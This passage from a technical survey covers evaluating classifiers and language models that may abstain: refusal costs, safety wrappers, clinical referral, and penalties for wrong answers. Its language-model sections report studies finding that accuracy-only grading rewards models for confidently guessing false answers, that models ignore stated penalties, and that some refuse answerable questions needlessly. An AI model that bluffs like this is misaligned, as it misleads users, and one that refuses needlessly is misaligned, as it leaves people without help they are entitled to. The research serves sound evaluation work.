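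Rejection quality also equals the share of errors refused divided by the share of correct predictions refused. At the middle threshold these shares are 90% and 17.8%, which gives a rejection quality of 5.06. A rule that refuses one error and nothing else has an infinite rejection quality, even if it accepts the other 99 errors. The measure also depends on the classifier's accuracy before any refusals. In one of Condessa and colleagues' illustrations, a classifier refuses 20% of its inputs, and three quarters of the refused predictions are errors. Its rejection quality is only 3.67, because 45% of its labels were wrong before any refusals. Rejection quality is higher at the middle threshold, although only 36% of the predictions refused there are errors.

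Nonrejected accuracy, classification quality and the refusal rate together determine the whole table, though no single measure does. At the middle threshold, the classifier labels 750 of the 1,000 inputs and refuses 250. Its nonrejected accuracy of 98.7% means that 740 of the labelled inputs are correct and 10 are errors. Its classification quality of 0.83 means that it handles 830 inputs correctly, so 90 of the refused inputs would have been misclassified and the other 160 would have been correct.

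### Comparisons that need no costs

Condessa and colleagues identify three cases in which one refusal rule beats another on the same classifier whatever a refusal costs, provided it never costs more than an error:

- If both rules refuse the same number of inputs, the one that returns more correct labels is better.
- If both return the same number of correct labels, the one that refuses more is better, because its extra refusals replace wrong labels.
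- If both return the same number of wrong labels, the one that refuses less is better, because it returns more correct ones.

These cases follow from a more general test. If a refusal counts as ρ errors, the total loss is M + ρU, where M is the number of errors and U is the number of refusals. The loss is linear in ρ, so a rule that is no worse than another at ρ = 0 and at ρ = 1 is no worse anywhere between. At ρ = 0 only errors count. At ρ = 1 errors and refusals count equally, so the rule with more correct outputs has the lower loss. A rule with fewer errors and more correct outputs than another therefore has a lower loss at every ρ between 0 and 1. For example, a rule with 750 correct, 8 wrong and 242 refused would beat the middle threshold (740, 10 and 250), although the two rules have no count in common.

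When one rule makes fewer errors and another gives more correct outputs, an evaluator can't rank them without penalties for errors and refusals. Every pair of thresholds in the 1,000-input example has this trade-off. The evaluator can only calculate the refusal penalty at which the two thresholds break even, taking the penalty for an error as 1. This is the number of errors avoided divided by the number of extra refusals. It is 60 / 100 = 0.6 between no threshold and the low one, 30 / 150 = 0.2 between low and middle, and 8 / 250 = 0.032 between middle and high.

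| Cost of a refusal, as a share of an error | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | No refusals |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Low threshold |
| 0.032 to 0.2 | Middle threshold |
| Below 0.032 | High threshold |

At the earlier costs of $10 per check and $200 per error, a ratio of 0.05, the middle threshold is best, although neither selective risk nor classification quality is best at that threshold. Condessa and colleagues rescale the break-even cost to run from −1 to 1 and call the result relative optimality. It is 1 if every extra refusal catches an error and −1 if every one withholds a correct prediction. The step from no threshold to the low one scores 0.2, and the step from low to middle scores −0.6.

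### Safety wrappers

Safety engineers use the same four-part table but measure the benefit and the loss separately. Zoppi and colleagues' safety wrappers turn some misclassifications into omissions. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a wrapper by the errors that still get through and the correct outputs that it blocks, both as shares of all inputs. The paper also uses the share of errors that the wrapper catches, D / (M + D), and the share of refusals that catch an error, D / (D + W).

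| Threshold | Residual errors | Correct outputs lost | Errors caught | Refusals that catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.0% | 60% | 60% |
| Middle | 1.0% | 16.0% | 90% | 36% |
| High | 0.2% | 40.2% | 98% | 19.6% |

The tolerable number of lost outputs depends on the surrounding system. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a car can brake when its obstacle detector returns nothing, but an aircraft can't simply stop.

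SPROUT is a wrapper that works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities and needs no access to the classifier's internals. For each input, it computes several measures of uncertainty. Some use only the class probabilities, such as one minus the largest probability. Others compare the classifier's label with the labels that other classifiers give the input, or with those the same classifier gives to similar training examples. Another is a separate network's error in reconstructing the input, which tends to be higher for unfamiliar data. A second-stage classifier, the adjudicator, uses these measures to predict whether the label is wrong. If it predicts an error, SPROUT blocks the label.

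Khokhar and colleagues tested SPROUT on 31 tabular datasets and 4 image datasets. The tabular datasets cover network intrusions, spoofed biometric readings, hardware failures and connected devices. They trained each adjudicator on some datasets and tested it on others, to see whether a ready-made adjudicator would work on a new task. For classifiers trained on labelled tables, they used 26 datasets for training and 5 for testing, in five splits. For images, they trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, with six neural networks.

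SPROUT performed best on SDN20, a network-intrusion dataset on which logistic regression mislabelled 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT caught every error while refusing 22.64% of inputs, so it withheld about one correct prediction per 10,000 inputs. On Food-101, it reduced the image network AlexNet's errors from 16.69% to 3.28% of inputs. It caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10, but only a small share on two other image datasets, Flower and FER2013. For classifiers trained without labels, it at least halved the errors but missed many on a power-plant dataset.

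A refusal rate that matches the classifier's error rate does not show that the wrapper refused the right inputs. On UNSW, another intrusion dataset, SPROUT refused about as many inputs as the neural network TabNet had mislabelled, but many errors still got through. When the two totals are equal, the number of errors that remain equals the number of correct predictions the wrapper withheld.

The SDN20 result also needs a comparison with the classifiers inside the wrapper. SPROUT's version for labelled tables uses XGBoost, a strong tree-based method, and several other classifiers as checkers. Measures of agreement with these checkers account for 87% of the adjudicator's total feature importance, a standard estimate of how much each input contributes to its predictions. When SPROUT blocks a label from logistic regression, it may be because a stronger classifier chose a different label. An engineer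 who can run XGBoost as a checker should also test it as the main classifier, since it might label many of the refused inputs correctly. SPROUT also made classification about four times as slow for labelled tables and about five times as slow for images.

### Referring Pap smears to a specialist

In cervical screening, a classifier that abstains on an image can refer it to a specialist. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, tested such referral on the Herlev dataset of 917 single-cell images, 242 normal and 675 abnormal. They trained two small neural networks, Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M, and compared the better one, Swin-Tiny, with an ensemble that averages the class probabilities of both. The confidence score was the larger of the two class probabilities, adjusted to bring it closer to the observed accuracy. They split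 the images into five parts and tested on each part after training on the others, so each image was tested once.

| | Swin-Tiny | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with no referrals | 31 (3.38%) | 25 (2.73%) |
| Abnormal cells labelled normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells labelled abnormal | 21 | 11 |
| Highest coverage with no errors | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Referral rate at that coverage | 81.7% | 27.2% |
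| Correct predictions referred (approximate) | 718 | 224 |

Without referrals, the difference in accuracy between the ensemble and Swin-Tiny was not statistically significant. But to avoid every error in the test, Swin-Tiny had to refer three times as many images as the ensemble. The ensemble's advantage is that it was better at ranking correct predictions above errors, and the area under its risk-coverage curve was about half that of Swin-Tiny. Its probabilities were less accurate, differing from its actual accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for Swin-Tiny.

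The ensemble refers about nine correct predictions for every error it catches, so its classification quality drops from 0.973 without referrals to about 0.76 with them. The break-even cost is more useful than this drop for judging whether referral is worthwhile. Referring 249 images avoids 25 errors, so referral is worthwhile if a specialist's check costs less than about a tenth as much as an average error. For Swin-Tiny, the check would have to cost less than about a twenty-fifth as much.

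The highest coverage with no errors is fragile because it depends on a single image, the most confident mistake. One highly confident error limits Swin-Tiny to 18.3%, regardless of where its other 30 errors rank. Albzour and Lam also found these coverages using the same predictions they used to report the results, and they warn against treating 72.8% as a validated setting for clinics. New images could well include errors above the same threshold.

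Risk-coverage figures also count both kinds of error equally, although a missed abnormality is more serious in screening than a false alarm. Without referrals, the ensemble misses four more abnormalities than Swin-Tiny. Almost three quarters of the Herlev images are abnormal, whereas most screening slides are normal, so the error and referral rates are unlikely to carry over to screening. Coverage of 72.8% does not mean 72.8% less work for specialists, because many of the covered images are labelled "abnormal" and those patients would still need follow-up.

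### When evaluators can't see the withheld labels

Classification quality, rejection quality and the share of errors caught all depend on the labels a classifier would have given to the inputs it refused. A vendor may keep these labels hidden. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat them as missing data and propose estimating the counterfactual score, which is the average score the classifier would get if it could not refuse. If a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the underlying classifier's accuracy.

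The counterfactual score matters when someone may use the hidden labels. A customer might try a free image classifier that refuses hard cases before paying for a version that labels everything. A hospital might need a program's best guess on a scan that its radiologist also finds unclear. If every refused case goes to a person who decides well without the program, the score matters much less than the labels the classifier returns.

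Choe and colleagues give an example in which classifiers A and B each receive 100 inputs. Both classify the first 50 correctly. On the other 50, A would be correct 80% of the time and B 60%, but each abstains on 40 of them, chosen at random.

| | Correct | Misclassified | Refused | Refused, label right | Counterfactual score | Classification quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 2 | 40 | 32 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
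| B | 56 | 4 | 40 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A returns more correct labels and fewer wrong ones than B with the same number of refusals, but B has the higher classification quality because more of its withheld labels would have been wrong. Condessa and colleagues designed their measures to compare refusal rules on a given classifier, and this example shows that classification quality can mislead when used to compare different classifiers.

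An evaluator who sees only the returned labels can estimate A's counterfactual score. A labelled 10 of the second 50 inputs and got 8 right. Because it refused at random within that half, the same 80% should apply to the 40 it refused. The estimate is therefore 50 correct in the first half and 40 in the second, or 90 out of 100.

Real classifiers refuse some kinds of input more often than others, so the general method needs two models. One predicts the score m(x) that the classifier would get on an input x, using the labelled inputs as training data. The other predicts the probability q(x) that the classifier will label x. The estimate is the average over all inputs of

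m(x) + (L / q(x)) × (s − m(x))

where L is 1 if the classifier labelled the input and 0 if it refused, and s is the score of the returned label. A refused input contributes only its predicted score. A labelled input also contributes a correction for the error in that prediction. If the classifier labels such inputs one time in five, the correction counts five times, to make up for the four similar inputs it refused. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the estimate can be good even if neither model is very accurate. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust.

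The method requires test data that was not used to train the classifier, which an evaluator can usually arrange. It also requires the classifier to have some chance of returning a label for every input. An ordinary threshold breaks this condition because it withholds labels for the same inputs every time, so the returned labels cannot establish how many of the withheld ones are correct. At the middle threshold of the 1,000-input example, the underlying accuracy could be anywhere from 74%, if all 250 withheld labels were wrong, to 99%, if all were right.

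Choe and colleagues tested the method on simulated classifiers that refuse inputs near the boundary between two classes. With flexible models for m and q, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between the classifiers in about 95% of 1,000 runs. With linear models, the intervals never contained it, because the scores and the chance of refusal both changed nonlinearly.

Choe and colleagues also compared two versions of one image network, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8. The underlying network was the same, so the method was correct to find no significant difference, even though fixed thresholds violate its assumptions. They attribute this result to the two versions refusing similar images and having similar scores on them. An evaluator couldn't have known this from the returned labels.

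One proposed remedy for fixed thresholds is for a regulator to require vendors to give evaluators a version of the system that reveals its label in an agreed share of the cases it would normally refuse, chosen at random. The vendor could keep the rest of the system secret. A smaller share would reveal less of the product but make the estimate less precise, since each revealed label would represent more hidden ones.

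## Scores that charge for wrong answers

An evaluator who knows how harmful an error is can combine the three counts into one score. A correct label earns one point, a wrong label loses k points, and a refusal earns nothing. With C correct and M misclassified outputs, the total is

score = C − kM

where k is the penalty. At a penalty of zero, the score is just the number of correct outputs, and a refusal can never raise it.

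If a label has probability p of being right, returning it earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. Refusing earns zero, so the label is worth returning only if

p > k / (1 + k)

This break-even confidence is 50% at a penalty of 1, 80% at 4, 90% at 9 and about 97.6% at 40.

The penalty is the refusal cost in Chow's rule, written differently. Since C equals N − M − U, the score equals N − U − (1 + k)M. N is fixed, so the setting with the highest score is the one with the lowest value of

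M + U / (1 + k)

This is the total loss when each error adds 1 and each refusal adds 1 / (1 + k). With a penalty of 4, a refusal therefore adds a fifth as much as an error. The earlier costs of $10 per check and $200 per error have a ratio of 0.05, which corresponds to a penalty of 19.

In the 1,000-input example, the best setting depends on the penalty:

| Threshold | Correct / misclassified / unassured | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 | Penalty 40 |
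|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 / 100 / 0 | 800 | 500 | 0 | −3,100 |
| Low | 860 / 40 / 100 | **820** | **700** | 500 | −740 |
| Middle | 740 / 10 / 250 | 730 | **700** | **650** | 340 |
| High | 498 / 2 / 500 | 496 | 490 | 480 | **418** |

The best threshold depends on the penalty for an error. The low threshold scores highest at a penalty of 1 and ties with the middle one at 4. The middle one scores highest at 9, and the high one at 40. The best choice changes at penalties of 0.67, 4 and 30.25, which are the numbers of correct outputs lost per error avoided with each move to the next higher threshold.

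A classifier that abstains on every input scores zero, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. A negative score therefore means that a classifier's labels do more harm than good, as long as abstaining does no harm in practice.

### What happens after a refusal

A refused input often goes to a human reviewer, who can also make mistakes. If the reviewer errs on 10% of referred inputs, the whole system makes these errors:

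| Threshold | Classifier's errors | Inputs referred | Reviewer's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Low | 40 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Middle | 10 | 250 | 25 | 35 |
| High | 2 | 500 | 50 | 52 |

Moving from the middle to the high threshold avoids 8 of the classifier's errors but adds 25 of the reviewer's, so the system makes 17 more errors overall. Referring an input to the reviewer reduces the expected number of errors only if the classifier is more likely than the reviewer to get it wrong. If the reviewer's error rate is 10%, the classifier should keep any label that has more than a 90% chance of being right. This 90% is also the break-even confidence at a penalty of 9.

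Staff time adds to the penalty for a refusal. With the earlier figures, each referral counts as 0.10 errors for reviewer mistakes plus 0.05 for time. The total of 0.15 lowers the threshold to 85%.

The table assumes that the reviewer's error rate is the same at every threshold, which may be wrong because inputs that confuse the classifier may also confuse people. Suppose the reviewer errs on 30% of the inputs that the classifier would get wrong and on 5% of the others. The reviewer's average error rate is then 20% at the low threshold, 14% at the middle one and about 10% at the high one, because higher thresholds refer a larger share of easy inputs. Total errors become 60, 45 and about 52. The middle threshold is still best, but the benefit of referral is smaller. A heavier workload could instead raise the reviewer's error rate. If 500 referrals overwhelmed the reviewer and doubled the error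 rate to 20%, the high threshold would lead to 102 errors, slightly more than with no refusals.

Evidence on how often reviewers err on referred inputs is hard to find. Geist labeled almost all the images he read in the NIST digit test correctly, but they came from the whole test rather than from the ones that machines refused, and he found some of them ambiguous. In *UtilityBench*, a test of language models, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) penalize a needless refusal by 2 points because the user may turn to customer support or another system. They chose that penalty rather than measuring what the follow-up costs or how often it fails. A hospital could measure its reviewers' error rate by giving them a sample of referred cases whose true class later tests have established.

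### Language models that may answer "I don't know"

A language model generates text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, but an evaluator can likewise count its replies to factual questions as correct, wrong or refusals ("I don't know"). The main difference is that a refusal is usually part of the text the model generates, rather than the result of a separate program comparing a confidence score with a threshold.

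Most tests of language models set the penalty to zero, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading encourages models to state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

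The incentive matters because developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing invented facts. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination would not help much while the main tests still favour guessing.

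*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy put o4-mini first.

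Penalties for wrong answers are common in exams for people, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The instructions explain the grading, so students know when a guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes doing the same for language models by adding a confidence target t to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and it loses t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. For a target of 0.75 it should be 3, but the 2025 paper prints 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The 2026 paper uses 3.

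Stating the target, and so the penalty for wrong answers, lets one model score best at every target by guessing when the penalty is zero and abstaining more as it rises. If the target is unstated, a model that abstains often does better under a high penalty, and one that guesses often does better under a low penalty. GPT-5-mini's accuracy overtook o4-mini's when the prompt explained how the grading worked.

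Papers write the same incentive on different scales. For a target of 0.8, these three are equivalent:

| Form | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Reward for refusing | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Penalty form divided by 5 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proof that guessing is worthwhile assumes a test-taker who tries to maximise the score. Several studies from 2026 tested whether language models do this when the prompt states the penalty for wrong answers.

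In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions from the very difficult HLE, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond and the school mathematics test GSM8K. They varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer up to 100, at which a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed, and telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

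Wang and colleagues then used a simple rule, instead of the models' own decisions, to determine when to answer. The rule withheld an answer if the model's stated confidence was below the break-even value. On HLE, this raised every model's score at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano's score, which the paper adjusts for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.517 to −0.169. All ten scores stayed below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. The rule could not fix overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence, for example, averaged 85% and differed from its accuracy by about 73 percentage points.

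A model that abstains often may still be ignoring the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open language models, taken from three stages of their training, on short factual questions. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." On 500 of the questions, the average abstention rates were:

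| Prompt | No target | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a large effect on abstention, but the target had almost none. The models abstained just as often at a target of 0.5 as at 0.75, so an evaluator who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that they were closely following the 0.75 target. Without the line, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 made the models abstain slightly less. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model abstained at one target but answered at a higher one, which is inconsistent if its confidence in the answer stays the same.

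Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule exactly, the average response was 0.037. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from applying the rule rather than judging the answer, although some models weighted their own judgement about as heavily as the stated probability.

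These 12 versions were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Eight other open models, some with as many as 32 billion, also barely reacted to the target when the prompt contained the added line. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 did abstain more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

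### Moving the decision, or training it

A program outside the model can guarantee that a higher target never leads to more answers. Moon asked each model, in a separate chat, whether its answer was correct, and converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers. The program released the answer only if this probability exceeded the target. Coverage fell from 46% at a target of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, the method scored clearly higher than the prompt with the added line, mainly because it released more answers. But the conversion used labels from the test questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of questions and applied it to another with rarer facts, the program released too many wrong answers at a target of 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

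Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found the same weakness even with a better filter. They trained a separate component to predict whether answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, were correct. On 2,000 trivia questions, this component raised coverage from the 20.2% achieved by a filter based on the original model's judgement to 30.9%, and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, it again beat that filter but scored lower than abstaining on every question would have. Training the answering model with penalties gave no consistent improvement.

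He, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* why such training has often failed. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The division thus removes the information that distinguishes one target from another. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals preserve this information, and such groups are rare.

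He and colleagues removed the division. With the same half-and-half group, the values become ±1 at a penalty of 1 and ±5 at a penalty of 9. Questions with high targets could then dominate the training, so the method gradually scales down their rewards without changing the break-even confidence. On eight benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on an average of about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% required by the highest target. Models trained with earlier methods barely changed as the target rose.

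A model's trained response to a stated target can also change sharply with a small change to the prompt. Moon trained a model to follow two stated targets, and it answered only 1% of questions at a target of 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised the share of questions answered to more than 93%.

### Testing products that search documents

A company that wants a language model to answer only from the company's documents can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages and the model uses them to write the answer. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial RAG products and a model without documents on 1,000 factual questions, three times each. They used a penalty of 4 for wrong answers but did not disclose it to the products, in order to measure ordinary behaviour.

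The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The test counted any answer to these questions as wrong, even if true, because it must have come from the model's memory or a guess.

| System | Accuracy | Refused | Answered without support in the documents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
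| No documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | Not applicable | −1.933 |

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI has the highest score at every whole-number penalty from 1 to 9. The rule for unsupported answers accounts for much of this difference. If true answers counted as correct regardless of their source, OpenAI would score about 0.87 and Gemini about 0.85 at a penalty of 4, and Gemini would lead slightly at a penalty of 1. So a company that only wants true answers could reasonably rank the two systems differently from one that needs every answer to come from its documents. OpenAI beats CustomGPT.ai under either rule and at any penalty, because it gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

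CustomGPT.ai employees wrote the study, and their product came last of the three. They discovered afterwards that the OpenAI and Gemini products had been instructed to decline unsupported questions while their own had not, so the refusal rates are not directly comparable. OpenAI's lead over Gemini narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance.

### When some errors cost more than others

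If every wrong answer carries the same penalty, a wrong film date counts as much as a wrong drug dose. UtilityBench instead gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty. In each group of four questions, language models picked the one where a mistake would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least serious. Lei and colleagues turned these choices into a numerical scale and compared some of the choices with human judgements.

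Half of the questions have an answer, and half require a refusal because, for example, they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. A correct answer or a necessary refusal earns one point, a wrong answer loses the question's own cost L, and a needless refusal loses a fixed price R. On an answerable question, answering is at least as good as refusing if

p − L(1 − p) ≥ −R, or p ≥ (L − R) / (1 + L)

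With a penalty of 9 for an error and none for a refusal, the break-even confidence for answering is 90%. The paper's usual refusal penalty of 2 lowers this to 70%. If the error penalty is no larger than the refusal penalty, the model should always answer.

The main result, UtilityAUC, averages the points over different limits on how many responses the system keeps, and runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models. The table shows four of them, with the shares of wrong and refused answers calculated from the published rates:

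| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Refusal required: refused | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 12.6% | 26.8% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 22.0% | 17.1% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 22.3% | 2.7% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 Plus answer almost the same share of questions correctly, but Qwen gives many more wrong answers where Gemini refuses, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. GPT-5.6 Sol answers far more questions correctly than Gemini 3.6 Flash, but also gives more wrong answers. If every wrong answer carries the same penalty and refusals carry none, Gemini 3.6 Flash would overtake GPT-5.6 Sol on the answerable half of the questions at a penalty of about 2.

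The item-by-item penalties only partly explain the ranking. Half of the questions require a refusal, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refuses 92% of these, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini would also lead, by 77% to 69%, on a simple average of the success rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, with no penalties. GPT-5.6 Sol might be the better choice for a service whose users rarely ask unanswerable questions. More reasoning time raised the share of correct answers in all four models that Lei and colleagues tested, but it also made them answer more questions that they should have refused. UtilityAUC rose in some models and fell in others.

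### Objections to a fixed penalty

Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty for a wrong answer should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary penalty makes grading fair if the instructions state it. This works for comparing how well models follow a rule, but a hospital choosing a threshold needs penalties that reflect harm in its own setting. The penalties in UtilityBench do not meet this need, because they come from language models comparing questions in general terms.

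The three categories are also crude. An answer can be nearly right, vague, hedged or incomplete, and a date can be wrong by a year or by a century. Kalai and colleagues call their scheme a "false trichotomy" but argue that it is still better than grading with only two categories. The boundaries between categories also affect results. Many of the abstentions in Moon's test were replies that never openly declined to answer, and for some models a simple search for refusal phrases found almost none of them.

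If the penalty for wrong answers is high enough that most models score below zero, a program that refuses every question outscores them, although nobody would use it. That ranking is correct if refusals have no downside, but they usually do. Penalizing needless refusals lowers the break-even confidence and gives the program that always refuses a negative score on questions that have answers.

Testing at several penalties avoids relying on a single one, but an average of the results still depends on how the evaluator weights them. At penalties of 1, 4, 9 and 40, the middle threshold in the 1,000-input example has the highest average score, 605 against 320 for the low one. If the evaluator first divides each score by 1 + k, as the third form of the rule does, the low threshold has the highest average, 145.5 against 144.6 for the middle one. The ranking changes because the first average gives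 much more weight to the result at a penalty of 40. Reporting the score at each penalty, together with the three counts, lets readers apply their own penalty.

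## Measures over all thresholds

A researcher who proposes a new confidence score usually doesn't know which threshold its users will choose. One hospital may let its classifier abstain on 5% of scans and another on 40%, and a score that beats another at one threshold can lose to it at the other. Researchers therefore often compare methods by averaging performance over all possible thresholds. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) compares this with binary detection, where researchers judge a detector by the area under its ROC curve rather than by one point on it.

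An evaluator averages over thresholds by ranking the test predictions from most to least confident and adding them to the labelled set one at a time. Suppose two systems each make ten predictions and get two wrong. System A's errors are its most and least confident predictions, at ranks 1 and 10. System B's errors are at ranks 5 and 6.

| Inputs labelled | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Generalized risk, A | Generalized risk, B |
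|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 10% | 20% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 10% | 20% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 30.3% | 14.9% | 11% | 11% |

B makes fewer errors when the systems label up to four inputs, and A makes fewer when they label six to nine. The averages in the bottom row are the two main measures over all thresholds. B looks twice as good as A by average selective risk, but the two systems tie on average generalized risk.

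### AURC and its excess and normalized forms

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average height of that curve. On a test set of N predictions it is

AURC = (1/N) × [E(1)/1 + E(2)/2 + … + E(N)/N]

where E(t) is the number of errors among the t most confident predictions. Lower is better. Traub and colleagues credit the measure to Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) and describe it as the most prevalent multi-threshold measure in the field. Some papers plot accuracy against the refusal rate instead, and the area under that curve is one minus the AURC.

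Refusing at random does not change the expected selective risk, so a random confidence score has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, which is 0.20 here. A's ranking (AURC 0.303) is much worse than random, and B's (0.149) is somewhat better.

AURC combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of its ranking, so a lower value doesn't show which of the two improved. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) used a separate image-and-text model to score how well machine-written captions matched their photographs. With the same scoring model and photographs, AURC was 0.136 for captions from BLIP-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and 0.102 for captions from Qwen-2.5-VL (7 billion). Sarkar and colleagues attributed the difference to better captions.

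Excess AURC is an attempt to remove the effect of accuracy. It subtracts AURC*, the value that the same predictions would have if every error ranked below every correct prediction:

excess AURC = AURC − AURC*

With errors at ranks 9 and 10, AURC* is (1/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 0.031, so the excess is 0.272 for A and 0.118 for B. But subtracting AURC* doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, as Traub and colleagues note from earlier work. In a large test set with error rate e, AURC* is about e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), so a random ranking has an excess of about −(1 − e) ln(1 − e). This excess is 0.095 at an error rate of 10% and 0.25 at 30%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

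Normalized AURC fixes this by dividing the excess by the excess of a random ranking:

normalized AURC = (AURC − AURC*) / (error rate − AURC*)

A perfect ranking gives 0 and a random one gives 1 on average, whatever the classifier's accuracy. A has 1.61 and B has 0.70. Some papers reverse the scale so that higher is better.

### Failure-detection AUROC

The simplest measure of ranking alone takes every pair made of one correct and one wrong prediction, and counts how often the correct one has the higher confidence score:

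failure-detection AUROC = (pairs with the correct prediction ranked higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

In the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for failure detection, a tie counts as half a pair. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5 on average. This measure shouldn't be confused with the AUROC of a disease detector.

Each system above has 8 × 2 = 16 such pairs. In A, the error at rank 1 is above all eight correct predictions and the error at rank 10 is below them all, so 8 of the 16 pairs are in the right order. In B, four correct predictions are above both errors, so 8 pairs are again in the right order. Both systems therefore have an AUROC of 8/16 = 0.5.

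AUROC does not depend on how many errors a classifier makes. A classifier with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9 ranks above one with 99% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.8, even though the first makes twenty times as many errors when neither abstains. Changing how a network computes its confidence often changes its labels too, so a new method can raise AUROC while lowering accuracy.

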